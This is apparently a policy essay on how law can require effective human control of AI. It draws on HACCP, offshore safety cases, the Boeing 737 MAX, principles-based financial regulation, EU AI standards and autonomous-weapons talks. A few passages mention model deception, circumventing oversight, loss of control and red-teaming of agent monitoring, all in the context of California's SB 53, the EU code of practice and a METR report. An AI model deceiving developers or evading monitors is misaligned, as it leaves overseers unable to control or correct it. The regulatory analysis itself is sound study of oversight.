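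### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum apply this reasoning to AI as a whole. They object to the popular idea that AI needs "guardrails", because a guardrail follows a road that somebody has already mapped. Their first premise is that a regulator writing a fixed rule must know in advance which actions or results to demand.

Their second argument is that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to know this. AI is a collection of technologies with different designs, uses and harms. They compare the Tempe crash with a photo-sorting tool that labelled Black people as gorillas, and with the suicide of a 14-year-old girl in London, to which a coroner found social media had contributed. No single design standard or test would have dealt with all three.

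The third premise is that companies know their own systems better than a regulator does, so the law should make them look for risks and manage them. For the last premise, Coglianese and Crum argue that management duties keep a company's managers and engineers watching the system throughout its life, just as a leash, unlike a guardrail, needs somebody to hold it.

The first two premises are convincing for AI in general, and the authors accept exceptions. A regulator could, for example, require a chatbot to offer a crisis line to anyone who asks about self-harm. The third premise is weaker, because a company's knowledge helps the public only if the company uses it to do so. Coglianese and Lazer had already noticed that if only a firm's own experts could find a hazard, the firm can leave it out of the plan with little fear that an inspector will catch the omission.

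It also matters who has control. The software company's managers might control the tool closely by tracking its errors and correcting it every month, while no official at the agency ever reviewed a refusal. That could be enough for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who don't require a person to check each output, but not for a claimant who is legally entitled to a decision by a human.

Coglianese and Crum leave open when to require a leash. They suggest asking whether a person doing the same task would face regulation, and what is the worst that could happen because of the AI. The benefits tool easily qualifies on both counts. They also leave open which measures to require, such as audits, staff training or deliberate attempts to make the system fail. They say the measures should be stricter where a tool could do more harm or has caused trouble before, but they don't specify how much stricter.

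People could play several roles, including auditing the AI system, guiding its training, and working alongside it on each task. Anyone drafting a human control requirement has to choose among these roles, whereas a general duty to manage risk would leave that choice to the company.

### Who can tell a good plan from a bad one?

The main objection to this form of regulation is that government can enforce the duty to plan much more easily than the quality of the plan. An inspector can see that a plan exists, covers the required topics and has a recent date on it, but may lack the expertise to judge whether it would work.

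The early years of HACCP support this. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates seafood, could visit fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line each time. On about half the visits that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

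The USDA had far more staff, with inspectors continuously present in every meat and poultry plant. Those inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the plan was any good. In 2002, officials in its two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans.

Vague planning duties also create a risk of regulatory capture. Massachusetts asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer warn that when criteria are this loose, some inspectors may interpret them in the firm's favour. Tighter criteria reduce that risk but take away the flexibility that justified the approach. Hiring private auditors saves public money, but an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

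Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, cite a British study that supports the objectors' concern. Sites with a formal environmental management system kept better records and trained their workers more than similar sites without one, but they had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. In most of the other studies they cite, firms with such systems usually polluted less. However, many of those firms had adopted the systems voluntarily, and their managers may already have cared more about pollution. One wood products company they describe introduced its system after the government had sued it over air pollution, so either the system or the lawsuit could explain its improvement.

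North Sea oil regulators partly solved this problem by checking the controls that operators design, but this was expensive. Britain requires each offshore operator to submit a safety case, a document that identifies an installation's major risks and justifies how the operator will control them. According to the National Academies, the British regulator reviews about 100 of these a year, using specialists in subjects from well engineering to diving, and bills the operators for the time. Norway's regulator had to retrain its staff and hire many technical experts when it moved to this kind of regulation. Its teams work inside the operators' onshore control rooms and check that the operators do what they promised.

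Both regulators also rely on trust between officials, companies and unions, which has drawbacks. The public cannot read the safety cases, and one speaker from a coastal community told the National Academies that operators might have too much freedom to decide which risks matter. Someone refused benefits might make the same complaint about an agency that agreed its review system privately with a friendly regulator.

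### What planning laws achieved

The best test of compulsory planning comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare changes at plants under these laws with changes at plants elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The difference was roughly 30%, but it seems to have faded after about six years.

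That is a substantial effect for laws that set no pollution limits. It could have faded because the plants had already made the cheap improvements, which would mean the laws had largely succeeded, or because planning had become routine. Research has not settled how well management duties work in the long run, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* warns that they can become rote paperwork even at firms that took them seriously at first.

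The data are also open to some doubt because plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators were able to verify the reports. A drop in reported releases therefore doesn't always mean that pollution fell.

In Massachusetts, about 80% of the plants in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, although the law did not require them to. In food safety, Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found fewer illnesses after HACCP became compulsory for juice producers. Norway's regulator estimates that the risk of a major offshore accident fell by about 50% in a decade. The estimate is based on a weighted count of smaller incidents such as gas leaks and has no comparison group, so better technology could explain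 part of the fall.

Human control of AI differs from these cases in two ways that make success less likely. The pounds of chemicals and the people who fell ill could be counted, so a regulator could notice if the plans stopped working. Nobody keeps a comparable count of wrong decisions that a reviewer should have stopped. The firms also had their own reasons to follow their plans, because wasted chemicals cost money and food poisoning drives customers away. A welfare agency has much less to gain from correcting a wrong refusal, so a law that required it only to plan would probably achieve little.

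### Four seconds to react

The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about letting a company judge its own safety work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is short of specialists, certifies American aircraft and allows manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

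Boeing's safety analysis relied on human control, assuming that if the MCAS software activated wrongly, the pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the people who were meant to be the safeguard did not know it existed. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide what training pilots need.

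Aircraft certification is not purely management-based, because detailed technical rules also apply. The delegation had existed for decades, during which flying became very safe, so it does not always fail. But the case shows that a plan can include a human safeguard and pass through an official process even though it depends on an assumption the company had reason to doubt. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf.

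The benefits agency's plan might make a similar assumption, such as that officials will notice when the tool has failed to retrieve a medical report. An auditor would need to ask for the evidence behind that assumption, including any test that came out badly.

### What AI law asks companies to plan

Several governments already use this form for AI. Canada, for example, requires federal agencies to assess the impact of algorithmic systems before using them to replace human decision-makers, according to The Regulatory Review. The European Union and California go further, and they treat human control quite differently.

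Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk in a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life. They must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and reassess the risks once the system is in use. Coglianese and Crum describe this requirement as a leash. Article 9 does not require a human reviewer, but the provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have. The software company therefore could not build a safeguard that works only if benefits officials understand statistics.

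Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for tasks such as testing, record-keeping and incident reporting, and a statement of which staff are responsible for what. This supports tracing in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, since an investigator can identify who was responsible. For most high-risk uses, including public benefits, providers assess their own conformity and no outside body checks it. Before public bodies first use such a system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. The Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties along with those in Article 14.

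For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to write a framework for managing systemic risks, apply it to each model, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. They must always consider the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also expects independent outside evaluators to test models, with some exceptions. But companies themselves propose and justify the level of risk they consider acceptable.

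California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes similar planning compulsory for large developers of the most advanced models. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risk that a model the company uses internally will circumvent its oversight mechanisms. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, which partly addresses the problem of hidden hazards.

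In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, SB 53 enforces both planning and implementation. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. But the law sets no minimum quality for the framework, so a company that met a weak framework would be safer from penalties than one that fell short of an ambitious one.

SB 53 also does not require an outside audit, though outside checks can be valuable. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*), and OpenAI then extended the monitoring.

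### Reading the agency's file

Suppose the benefits law required the agency to design and document its own human control. The agency's file would begin with a map of the process from claim to letter. For each step, it would list how a wrong refusal could arise or go unnoticed, what the agency does about it, what limit applies and who has the authority to stop the process. The file would also include evidence, such as training records, daily workloads, the results of the agency's own rechecks, and a note of each failure and what changed afterwards.

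An auditor can check an agency's documents or how well its review system performs. Checking that the file is complete, current and signed is quick and will catch an agency that did nothing, but a review system that exists only on paper can pass this check every year. Auditing performance means finding out whether the system works as the file describes and whether it stops wrong refusals.

The auditor could start by comparing the file with records that the agency keeps for other reasons. If the plan limits each official to 60 files a day, and officials work 220 days a year, one official can review 13,200 files a year. The agency would need four reviewers for its 50,000 cases. If the payroll shows two, the agency is either breaking its limit or leaving files unread, even if the workload log shows otherwise.

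Next, the auditor could check whether the agency's own rechecks ever find mistakes. Suppose the agency says that it rechecks 20 signed refusals every week, or 1,040 a year, and has never found a mistake. If officials caught 40% of the tool's 1,000 errors, about 1.2% of signed refusals would be wrong, and the rechecks should have found 12 or 13 of them. The chance of finding none would be about three in a million. Either the officials catch nearly all the errors or the rechecks are not real, and the auditor could find out which by planting a few errors.

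The file should also have changed in response to events. The auditor might take ten refusals that a tribunal overturned and ask which control should have stopped each one. In a working system, somebody has already asked that question, and the plan has a new version dated soon after the ruling. If the plan has not changed in three years while the software company has updated the tool six times, nobody is using the plan.

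Auditors should visit while officials are reviewing claims, since the fish inspectors who arrived when the line was idle learned little. They should also talk to reviewers without managers present. The North Sea regimes require operators to involve workers in preparing safety cases, and the benefits officials would know best whether they can overrule the tool in practice.

All this depends on the agency being willing to record its failures. If the regulator fines the agency for every recorded error, the agency will learn to record fewer. Coglianese and Lazer note that governments met the same problem with environmental audits and tried to assure firms that the audit documents would generally not be used against them. A benefits regulator could make a similar promise about errors that the agency finds, reports and corrects, and keep its heaviest penalties for errors the agency hides. The promise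 should cover fines but not repayments, because claimants would still need their money back.

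## Who decides what a vague requirement means?

Parliament could also leave out the planning and paperwork and require only that oversight of the benefits tool be "effective". The agency's managers would then be the first to turn that word into staffing levels and screen designs, with advice from lawyers and the company that sold the tool. An inspector might later disagree with the managers, and a court might disagree with the inspector.

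### What a principle can reach

Vague requirements are useful because legislators cannot foresee everything they will need to regulate. The FSA fined Citigroup over its traders' bond sales. The traders had sent orders for more of a German government bond than existed, and at least one market had to close. Black points out that neither the rule-makers nor anyone else in the market had imagined such a strategy, so only a broad principle could cover it.

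Human control has the same problem. A rule about five minutes per file works when a tool makes a recommendation and an official signs it. If the agency replaced that tool with a team of AI agents that read the claim, phone the claimant and settle most questions before any official looks, it would be unclear what counts as the file or when the five minutes begin. The requirement that oversight be effective would still apply.

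Principles are harder to dodge. A manager who tells staff to open ten files at once has complied with the five-minute rule, but would struggle to call the result effective oversight. Someone applying a principle also has to ask what the review is for. The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to prevent the misselling of financial products, and that having so many of them led firms to focus on the letter of the rules rather than their purpose.

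Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles for the most capable AI systems, because many safety practices are still new and the risks change quickly. They say this requires regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers comply, and governments to urgently build up their own expertise. Most of their argument depends on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The American meat inspectors who could not judge a plant's safety plan are some evidence against it. If an inspector can't judge the agency's review system, the agency itself will decide what "effective" means.

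### How principles grow rules

Black identifies seven paradoxes of regulating by principles. Several explain how a vague requirement becomes detailed while its text stays the same.

The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, did not say what proportion of a company's shares the public must be able to buy, but the exchange had a rule of thumb of at least 10%. Regular advisers knew this, but a newcomer who read only the rulebook would not. Officials develop such rules of thumb because they save thinking and help them to treat similar cases alike. An inspector of benefits agencies would soon develop one, perhaps that spending less than three minutes on a file looks bad. Black uses the term "interpretive paradox" for the way a generally worded principle can be quite precise in practice.

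Firms push in the same direction. A firm that has to interpret a principle risks the regulator disagreeing, so it asks for guidance and then treats the guidance as binding. The FSA added to its principle that firms must treat customers fairly with six official goals, published reviews of good and poor practice, and many speeches, which compliance staff searched for hints of a change. Consultants sold ready-made systems for treating customers fairly. Black thought it reasonable to suppose that this made firms more alike, although the principle left them free to differ. Nobody had yet studied the effect in detail. The FSA's handbook still ran to several thousand pages.

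If a regulator never punishes breaches of a principle, the principle loses credibility. If it punishes every mistake, frightened firms demand detailed rules, which then displace the principle. A regulator that lacks political support may also avoid disputes, and principles give firms more to dispute. A firm can argue for months over what "a safe system of work" requires, but not over the prescribed size of a fire door.

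Principles also rely more on a firm's own compliance staff, who may be too weak for the role. Black cites a survey in which 30% of financial institutions said it was a significant obstacle that their boards did not fully accept or understand compliance.

The ethical paradox, as she calls it, is the most troubling for human control. A principle is supposed to make managers think about what is right, but it also makes them guess what the regulator will accept, and they can easily end up weighing the cost of complying against the expected fine. Suppose the agency's lawyers expect that three minutes per file would fail the test of effectiveness and five would pass. The extra two minutes come to about 1,670 hours a year, or one full-time post, at a cost of perhaps £50,000. If the fine is £2 million but the chance of an inspector noticing is 1%, the expected fine is only £20,000. A manager who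 treats compliance as risk management would choose three minutes. Managers can make the same calculation under a precise rule, but under a principle they can also believe that three minutes might be lawful.

Black's last paradox is that regulating by principles can build trust between a regulator and the firms it supervises, but works only if some trust exists already. Firms have to believe that the regulator won't punish an honest misreading, and the regulator has to believe that firms are trying to do more than the minimum. Black draws on the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who found that negotiation over principles suits firms that are well informed and well intentioned, and that bright-line rules work better for those that are neither. The benefits agency saves money on each wrong refusal that nobody notices, so a regulator would be unwise to assume that it has good intentions.

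### Thirty-one standards against five hundred

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) studied nursing homes in *The Politics of Legalism* and concluded that vague requirements make inspections more predictable. People usually assume the opposite, since two inspectors may understand "effective" differently.

In 1987 Australia replaced its rules for nursing homes with 31 broad standards, which government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated. One required a "homelike environment" and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. John and Valerie Braithwaite expected inspectors to apply the standards inconsistently, and the government's lawyers doubted that anyone could enforce them. The United States had over 500 federal standards for nursing homes by 1986. It cut them to 357 and then added more. Including state rules, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand.

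In the Australian study, an experienced independent nurse visited a sample of 50 homes alongside the official inspection team. The nurse and the team rated each home separately, without discussing it. The American studies compared two teams' lists of violations.

| Where | How researchers compared the inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two Australian states | Independent nurse and official team visited together; researchers compared their total scores | Reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect |
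| Wisconsin, 20 homes | Federal team followed the state team about a month later | Both teams cited 8% of all the violations that either cited |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | Second team followed a day after the first | Second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | Both teams visited at the same time | Both teams cited 58% of the violations |

The time between the two visits does not explain the poor American results. A home would normally fix problems after the first visit, but in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more violations than the first.

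The difference in measures is a bigger problem. If two American teams each cite 20 of 500 standards and have five citations in common, they agree about 470 of the standards (94%) but share only five of the 35 violations that either cited (14%). The low American figures therefore partly reflect a harsh measure.

Australia still does better in a rough conversion in the other direction. The homes in the study failed 13 of the 31 standards on average. Before conferring, the nurse and the team gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes. If they agreed that often on every standard, they would differ on about four of the 31 and share about 11 of the 15 failures that either of them found, or 73%. That is higher than any of the American results, but not dramatically higher than 58%.

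The Braithwaites also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, and their observations make the result easier to believe. An Australian team could keep 31 standards in mind, discuss the evidence on each and defend its ratings to the home's managers. American inspectors tended to notice a problem, look for a rule to cite it under, and tick the rest as met. One team found a home's food so bad that it didn't have time to investigate every dietary standard, so it rated them all as met and planned to send a dietician later. Adding rules had given these inspectors more discretion, since they could choose which ones to use.

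The Braithwaites themselves raise most of the objections to their study. The samples were small. With 500 standards, there are many more ways to file the same problem under different headings. The Australian comparison covered inspectors within a state, and the Braithwaites suspected serious inconsistency between states.

Inspectors can also agree with each other and still be wrong. American inspectors had to watch nurses giving out medicines, and they often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors on their visits. Two inspectors of the benefits agency might agree, after a day of friendly interviews, that its oversight was effective, but neither would know how many wrong refusals the officials catch unless somebody planted some as a test.

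So the study shows that people can apply vague words predictably under conditions that take work to create. In Australia, 93% of directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards, and when they rated their own homes they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time. Inspectors also knew whose opinion settled a doubtful case, so they asked the residents what counted as homelike instead of debating it. A benefits inspector could likewise ask refused claimants whether anybody had answered their objection, and ask officials when they last overruled the tool.

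No such community yet exists for "effective" oversight of AI. Inspectors trained in different Australian states disagreed about nursing homes, and we should expect more disagreement over Article 14, which has to cover hospitals, employers and police forces across the European Union.

### Northern Rock

A regulator and the firms it regulates can also form a shared understanding without involving anyone else. Northern Rock was an English mortgage bank that funded most of its lending by borrowing on financial markets. Those markets froze in August 2007. In September savers queued outside its branches in the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

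The FSA's principles already required the bank, like every firm, to maintain adequate financial resources and manage its risks responsibly. The FSA could have decided that a business that failed as soon as markets closed did neither. But its internal review, published in March 2008, found that supervisors had rarely met the bank and had not given it a programme for reducing its risks. Parliament's Treasury Committee, quoted by Black, found a "substantial failure of regulation".

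The committee aimed this criticism at risk-based supervision, the FSA's method for deciding which firms need most attention. This differs from regulation by principles, though the two were closely associated and lost favour together. The principles did not stop the FSA from acting, but a supervisor who wanted to act had to win an argument with a profitable bank about what "adequate" meant, in an unhelpful political climate. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, had complained that people saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". Black describes regulation by principles as a weapon in London's battle with New York for financial business.

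The FSA's principles became weaker without any change to their wording. It is debatable whether this was regulatory capture, since an overstretched supervisor can also fail to check what firms are doing.

Precise rules gave no better protection. Basel II, the international rules on bank capital, set long formulas for how much of its own money a bank must have, but let a bank use its own models if its regulator agreed. The FSA gave Northern Rock this permission in June 2007, and within weeks the bank announced a rise of about 30% in its interim dividend. Black (2010) concluded in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the crisis had badly damaged the reputation of principles and that detailed rules "did not fare much better".

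### Lobbying and exemptions

Capture can happen while legislators write a law, while firms put it into practice, or while a private committee works out the technical detail. Lobbying over the text is the most familiar form, and how the law is written affects what lobbyists ask for. If the text is precise, they naturally ask for an exemption. In 2000 the US Congress put most privately negotiated derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset or event, out of reach of the federal market regulators, as the financial industry had wanted. The detailed rules for other markets did not cover these contracts. The insurer AIG then sold huge amounts of one kind, which amounted to insurance against other people's bad debts, and needed a government rescue in 2008.

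Besides letting legislators exempt the police from the two-person check, the AI Act lets a provider treat a system on the high-risk list as not high-risk if, for example, it only performs a preparatory task. The provider makes that assessment itself. A company might argue that the benefits tool merely prepares the official's decision. That argument would probably fail, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, but a tool that only sorted the incoming post might qualify.

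Lobbyists can accept a vague text and concentrate on keeping it vague. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) trace how Article 14 came about. The Commission's 2020 white paper gave fairly concrete examples of human oversight, such as having a person review and validate a system's output before it takes effect, or review every decision afterwards. Article 14 as enacted requires neither. It requires measures in proportion to the risk, and Griesel and Matschak think proportionality was decisive in the negotiations.

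This change does not prove capture. The Commission's expert group had already suggested in 2019 that intensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision, and a hospital and a stadium need different measures. But the change left Griesel and Matschak unsure how a provider could meet the requirement with a system whose economic purpose is to decide without people.

### When firms define compliance

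Firms can also shape a vague law without lobbying. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happened after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it. Employers had to show they were complying, so they set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another until they became standard. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes from within the organisations it regulates.

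She and her colleagues tested the idea in 2011 on 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Judges deferred most when the people suing had little power and when the case depended on something inside the organisation that a judge could not observe.

Both conditions hold for the benefits agency. Refused claimants are usually poor, and no judge can observe whether an official thought about a file. The agency can show a court its oversight policy, its certificates from a course on automation bias and a screen with an override button. If consultants sell the same package to every agency, then within a few years an agency will look negligent without it and compliant with it, whether or not its officials ever use the button.

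Judges don't have to accept this. When Uber told the Amsterdam court that its staff had reviewed drivers' cases, the court asked what the staff had actually contributed. Some of these structures do help people, but it is a problem when a court treats their existence as enough and stops asking for evidence, such as how many wrong refusals the officials caught.

### The committee behind "effective"

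The European Union is deliberately having a private committee write part of the meaning of "effective" oversight. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated essential requirements and left technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, their experts draft it, and the Commission assesses the result. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

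If the company that makes the benefits tool follows an approved standard on human oversight, an inspector who thinks officials can't oversee the tool would have to prove it. The company may show compliance in another way, but few companies would want to, because following the standard is safer.

That standard was late. Two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In October 2025 they took exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to the law firm CMS, several members of the committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

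Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* records that a standard on quality management took effect on 14 October 2026. Human oversight is covered by a separate standard, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry, lists as prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. It sets out terms, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. Once finished, it would give organisations that follow it a presumption of conformity only after the Commission had assessed it and published its reference.

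The next dispute is about who writes it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and only 9% from civil society. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that a task group within the committee had launched in March 2025. According to that questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

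The two counts conflict, and an outsider can't tell which is right, because the Commission had no official statistics, the membership list omits employers, and the code of conduct restricts experts from revealing one another's affiliations. Some of the difference may come from the categories, since a consultant could count as business in one and as independent in the other. A headcount also doesn't measure influence. A trade union body leads the group on inclusiveness, and a consumer organisation has experts in all the working groups. But the EU gives the union body about €366,000 a year for its work on all kinds of standards, and a large technology company can easily spend more than that on AI standards alone.

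The Commission also argued that a strong role for industry is reasonable, because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the result. This argument works for deciding how to build a stop button, but it is less convincing for deciding how much an overseer must understand before oversight counts as effective, because that depends on how much risk a claimant should bear.

The Commission does have some control. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and in February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. It also rejected an international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management duty, because the standard uses a different idea of risk. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after publication. A committee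 that wrote only what its members wanted would have trouble getting it past the Commission, the member states and the Parliament.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was less satisfied with public access. In her letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pressed the Commission on the lack of access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition. The Commission held that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies commercially. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

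Even a perfect standard would change little about the benefits agency's daily practice. The Commission's request covers the provider's duties but not Article 26, which governs deployers. Under its checklist for assessing standards, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not an operator's competence or resources. A standard could therefore require a screen that shows officials the evidence behind a refusal, but it would be an odd place to limit how many refusals one official may review in a day.

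### What counts as "meaningful"

Public regulators have done more to fill that gap, mostly under data protection law. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office tells organisations that reviewers must take an active part and must not apply a recommendation as a matter of routine. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against it, and they must weigh up and interpret it, consider all the available input data and take additional factors into account.

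These conditions make "meaningful" much easier to inspect. An official who sees only the tool's score does not meet them, because he has no input data to consider. Neither does an official who must ask a manager before overruling the tool. The conditions set no minimum review time, but an inspector could reasonably doubt that the lone official with two minutes per claim had considered all the available data in a thick disability file.

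The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance for comment in March 2025. It covered reviewers, technology and design, and process and governance, so it addressed causes of token review beyond the reviewer, such as time pressure or a confusing interface. If a screen shows the recommended refusal in large red letters and puts the claimant's documents three clicks away, the agency should change the screen before it blames the official.

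The AI Act instructs the Commission to write guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and others on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by the late standards. It was not then planning to use its power to write binding technical specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

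Guidance of this kind does not bind a court. A regulator can change it without going back to Parliament, so it is quicker to correct than a statute but also quicker to weaken. An agency's lawyers will probably treat it as a rulebook anyway, as banks treated the FSA's speeches, and a cautious agency may end up having each official tick a box to say they have considered additional factors.

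## What happened when states negotiated human control of weapons?

States have argued for more than a decade about how to word a requirement for human control of weapons, and any country that disliked a wording could block it. An army that interprets a vague requirement loosely risks less than a benefits agency that does the same, because the army answers mostly to its own government's lawyers, while the agency may eventually face an inspector or a judge.

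The argument concerns autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines these as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses every target on a screen is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

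The main forum for the talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a measure that all the others want. They agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on the conduct of war, applies to autonomous weapons. Under IHL, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage they expect, and take precautions. The parties disagree about whether these rules are enough.

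### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The US Department of Defense set out its formula first, in Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A revision in January 2023 kept the phrase. Judgement in this sense can come well before an attack. A commander who studies the test results, picks a valley with no villages in it and releases a weapon there has exercised judgement, even if nobody can call the weapon back. The department also decides for itself what level is appropriate. But the directive adds a procedure to the principle by requiring senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. That part is closer to management-based regulation.

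In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The word "control" suggests that a person can affect what the weapon does. Because the demand applies to individual attacks, a government cannot count one decision at the start of a campaign as control over everything that follows. "Meaningful" is no easier to measure here than in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing.

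The CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), whose draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combined the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and "context-appropriate" had much the same effect as "appropriate" in the directive.

American delegates pointed out that IHL does not itself require human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, British delegates accepted this but answered that armed forces need human control to comply with IHL. The advocacy group Article 36 added that the CCW exists to make new rules. The American point describes the law fairly but leaves open whether states should add to it.

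An earlier draft also prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human judgement and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the draft described such control only as needed. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack it. A ban would make a weapon that nobody could control illegal, whereas under the December 2025 wording the weapon might still be lawful and the army would have failed to take enough care with it.

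### A principle with five measures

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft between rounds of talks. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) puts a general requirement before a more specific list, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does. The general requirement is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. This is a principle, since somebody has to decide what is appropriate in each context.

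Suppose an army wants to send a drone into a valley to find enemy tanks and destroy them without further orders. The draft's next paragraph recommends that states:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
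- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning as it flies;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The army's own lawyers could easily check some of these measures, such as whether the drone has a limit on its area and flying time. But the draft contains no figures, so an army could limit the drone to 5 square kilometres for 20 minutes or to 5,000 square kilometres for a week. Only the word "adequately" and the ordinary law of war could rule out the second limit.

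The fourth measure does not guarantee that a person can stop the weapon. Because it is worded with "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall would satisfy it by destroying itself after an hour. The third measure depends on what counts as a "significant" change. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers at the talks, including campaigners, worried about that word.

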